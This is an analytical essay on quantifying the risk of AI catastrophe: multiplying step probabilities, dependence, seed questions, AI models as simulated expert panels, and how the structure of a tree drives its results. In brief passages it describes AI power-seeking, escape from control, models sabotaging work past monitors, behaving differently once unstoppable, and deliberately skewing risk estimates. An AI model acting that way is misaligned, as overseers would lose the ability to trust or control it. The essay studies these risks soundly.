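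SaferAI is now extending the work to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It plans to cover loss of control later, but with a more qualitative approach, so the method has not yet produced a probability of AI catastrophe.

Earlier in 2025, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues proposed a method that starts from the AI system instead of the attack. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, they argue that a model built on selected scenarios can miss hazards nobody thought to include. Assessors work through a catalogue of the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each entry, they trace routes forward from the system to possible harms and backward from harms to the system. They then place likelihood and severity in broad bands that span orders of magnitude, because there are no failure records to support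 finer estimates.

SaferAI's researchers consider the catalogue systematic but warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios, while their own method covers only a few scenarios in great detail. The bands reflect uncertainty better, but that uncertainty grows when probabilities are multiplied. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest calculating likelihood by multiplying the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. If assessors knew each factor only to within a band from 1% to 10%, the product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand.

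### A chain of four steps

The same arithmetic applies to AI catastrophe. The first estimates in this table are invented, and each assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | First estimate | Every estimate cut by half | Every estimate raised by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems able to take control from people exist by 2100 | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| At least one of them seeks power nobody meant it to have | 40% | 20% | 60% |
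| It escapes human control | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| People never regain control | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| All four | 2.4% | 0.15% | 12% |

The highest total is 81 times the lowest, even though the estimates for each step differ only by a factor of three. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so if each of the four estimates were equally likely to be 50% too high or 50% too low, independently of the others, 14 of the 16 combinations would give a total between about 0.45% and 4%. But independent errors are unlikely when the same people estimate every step. Someone who underrates AI in general will probably give estimates that are too low for all four steps.

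Multiplying separate estimates can also understate the total when the steps share a cause. Suppose an analyst thinks AI is equally likely to be powerful, which would give each of four steps a probability of 90%, or weak, which would give each 10%. Each step then has a probability of 50%, and multiplying the four gives 6%. The correct total is 33%, because all four steps are likely to happen if AI is powerful. Asking for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones happened solves this in principle. Each step that happens makes it more likely that AI is powerful, so the estimates for the second, third and fourth steps should rise to 82%, 89% and 90%. The total will still be too low if an expert ignores the condition and answers 50% every time.

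Existing models only partly account for dependence between the quantities they estimate. SaferAI's estimates for each stage of an attack assume that the earlier stages succeeded, but its researchers treat most other quantities as independent. Jackson and colleagues consider that assumption common and rarely justified, since a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Measuring how each pair is related would be laborious, because ten quantities form 45 pairs.

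The number of steps also affects the estimate. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, and an expert who never goes above 80% for any step will give a four-step chain a probability of at most 41%, a ten-step chain 11% and a 20-step chain about 1%. Splitting the same scenario into more steps can therefore make a risk look negligible without any new evidence. The effect also lowers confidence in claims of safety. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that an AI system is safe to release. That part consists of seven claims that must all be true, so a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each claim to be 95% confident in all seven.

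Leaving out a path more predictably makes the total too low. The four-step chain covers only an AI system that seizes power by itself. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a terrorist causes a catastrophe by using AI to design a pathogen, and a 2% chance that a gradual handover of decisions to machines causes one. If the paths are independent, the total is 1 − (0.976 × 0.99 × 0.98), or 5.3%, more than twice the 2.4% for the first path alone. Engineers can include a "leak" term, a probability for all the causes they haven't modelled, but SaferAI's researchers set theirs to zero for simplicity.

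Jackson and colleagues therefore describe many current models as lower bounds on risk. Such models are better suited to comparing safety measures than to supporting a claim that a system is safe enough. The total is a lower bound only if the included paths are not overestimated, and nobody can check this for the chain in the table.

### Which steps have seed questions

Splitting the risk lets analysts ask seed questions about some of the parts, even though there are none for the whole. The first step in the chain has many, such as next year's benchmark scores. For paths that involve human misuse, experts could forecast the number of ransomware attacks in a coming year, or the result of a trial that compares how well novices perform a dangerous task with and without an AI model. SaferAI hopes to register predictions of such trials in advance. Incident counts are less reliable as seeds, because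 databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether attackers used AI, even when other sources confirm that they did.

For the step in which a system escapes control, analysts could ask experts to predict how often a company's monitors will catch a model instructed to sabotage its work. The predictions would test their judgment about current safeguards and systems, which is only loosely related to whether a future system would escape control.

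There are no good seed questions (ones with known answers, used to test experts) for whether a system would seek power when it could succeed. Researchers test what models are inclined to do, but a system that behaves well while people can still stop it might act differently once they can't. There are no past cases for the last step, whether people regain control.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that step-by-step quantification fails at every stage for loss of control. Analysts have no agreed list of steps like MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of tactics used in cyberattacks. They also have no historical cases, and the tests of models' inclinations are too immature to provide figures. Event trees also need a clear starting event, but a company that lets AI write, check and deploy a little more of its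 code each month could lose control gradually, with no such event.

The steps without seed questions also affect the total most. Even if seed questions proved that the first step was certain, the estimate in the table would rise only from 2.4% to 4%. If the second and fourth steps were certain, it would rise to 12%.

### Language models as simulated experts

Estimating dozens of quantities for a model takes many hours from experts, who are already scarce. Specialists at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues suggested partly replacing experts in each field with skilled general forecasters, but doubted whether the forecasters could judge highly technical steps. Human panels also disagree. In an earlier SaferAI study, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with an AI model's help, and their averages differed by 16.6 percentage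 points.

Language models are a cheaper alternative. Lorenz and Fritz tested a method in which one model plays five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each specialist gives an estimate with reasons, and a mediator, also a model, summarises the answers so that the specialists can revise their estimates.

Lorenz and Fritz asked AI models simulating specialists to predict how often a particular AI agent had succeeded at a set of hacking tasks, given the scores of other agents. Across three benchmarks, predictions by two leading models of 2025 had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the real results and missed by about five points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average score. When the researchers hid the names of the agents, most of the skill disappeared, so the models were drawing on what they knew about which AI systems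 are strong. That knowledge is more useful for predicting a missing score than for judging an event that has never happened.

On the malware question, the model GPT-5.1 differed from one of the two human panels by 5 points, much less than the panels differed from each other. This doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was accurate, because it differed from the other panel by at least 11.6 points and nobody knows which panel was right.

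Simulated experts did worse at expressing uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true benchmark score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the 2019 ice-sheet study with two models. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' median estimates of sea-level rise were about 65 millimetres, while the human experts' median was 120. For 2300, the models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The models' training data probably included material about the original study, which should have made agreement easier.

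The direction of the error depends on the model. In Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario, simulated experts estimated a lower total risk than human experts did, and with more confidence. The gap grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Lorenz and Fritz ran the same scenario with newer models. GPT-5.1's estimates were close to the human ones, while Claude Opus 4.1's were higher on quantities such as the number of attackers.

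When one model plays five specialists, their estimates are not five independent opinions. In Lorenz and Fritz's test, specialists played by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average before the mediator's summary and by 0.5 points afterwards. The same specialist played by different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. As with the 241 models that answered ESPAI's extinction question, the size of the panel is a poor guide to how much independent evidence it provides.

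Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that an AI model estimating risks from AI is assessing the same kind of system as itself. A capable model might recognise such a study and deliberately skew its answers, and there would be no true values to check them against.

Simulated panels are still useful for finding faults in the questions. In the ransomware study, most of the simulated experts started from too low a figure for the ransom. Their written reasoning showed that they had multiplied the average payment by the share of victims who pay, although the question was only about victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, the estimates moved close to the human ones. Using simulated panels to catch such faults before human experts see the questions is safer than using them to estimate steps that have no seeds, where long horizons and missing data make the models least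 reliable.

### Who answers and who draws the tree

Breaking the catastrophe into steps can reduce career self-selection among respondents. A ransomware specialist probably didn't choose that career because of a view about human extinction, and doesn't need one to estimate how much AI helps an attacker. Researchers who find the extinction question too speculative, as Tim van Erven did, might answer a narrower question.

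For example, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. These experts are self-selected too, because people worried about engineered pathogens have a reason to go into biosecurity. But biologists and AI safety researchers enter their fields for different reasons, so they are less likely to be biased in the same direction.

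The people who break the catastrophe into steps are also self-selected, and their choice of steps affects the estimate. Suppose a sceptic and a worried analyst send their questions to the same experts, who give each step a 60% probability if the earlier steps have happened. The sceptic has drawn one path with eight steps, several of which require people to miss a chance to notice the danger and stop it. The worried analyst has drawn three independent paths with three steps each, any one of which would lead to catastrophe. The sceptic's estimate is about 2%, and the worried analyst's is about 52%.

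| Who drew the tree | Structure | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | One path of eight steps | 1.7% |
| Worried analyst | Three paths of three steps | 52% |

The thirtyfold difference comes from the analysts' views about how catastrophe could happen, since the experts' answers are identical. Career self-selection sorts people by these same views. A reader told only that neutral specialists had estimated every step could easily miss the analysts' influence.

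SaferAI's researchers prefer narrow questions partly because experts find them easier and agree on them more often. A commenter on their article replied that if experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the overall risk, they must disagree about how the answers fit together, and the organisers' model hides that disagreement. A tree of narrow questions can also leave out considerations that an expert would include when judging the overall risk directly. For cyberattacks, the commenter mentioned that criminals try harder when attacks pay better and companies spend more on defence when losses mount.

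SaferAI's researchers answered that a direct estimate leaves the expert's assumptions unstated, and that experts often interpret even narrow questions differently. They cited older studies in which people estimated a quantity better after splitting it into parts, but acknowledged that the gain might be lost when a simplified model recombines the parts. Nobody has compared direct estimates with split ones for AI.

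The commenter's objection is harder to answer for loss of control, because the structure is the main thing in dispute. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models on different assumptions and comparing the results. But if one team builds them all, the models may differ only in details that the team already thinks are open to question. Asking the experts to add or delete branches before they estimate anything would show where they disagree, and would give people outside AI safety some influence over the tree as well as its numbers.
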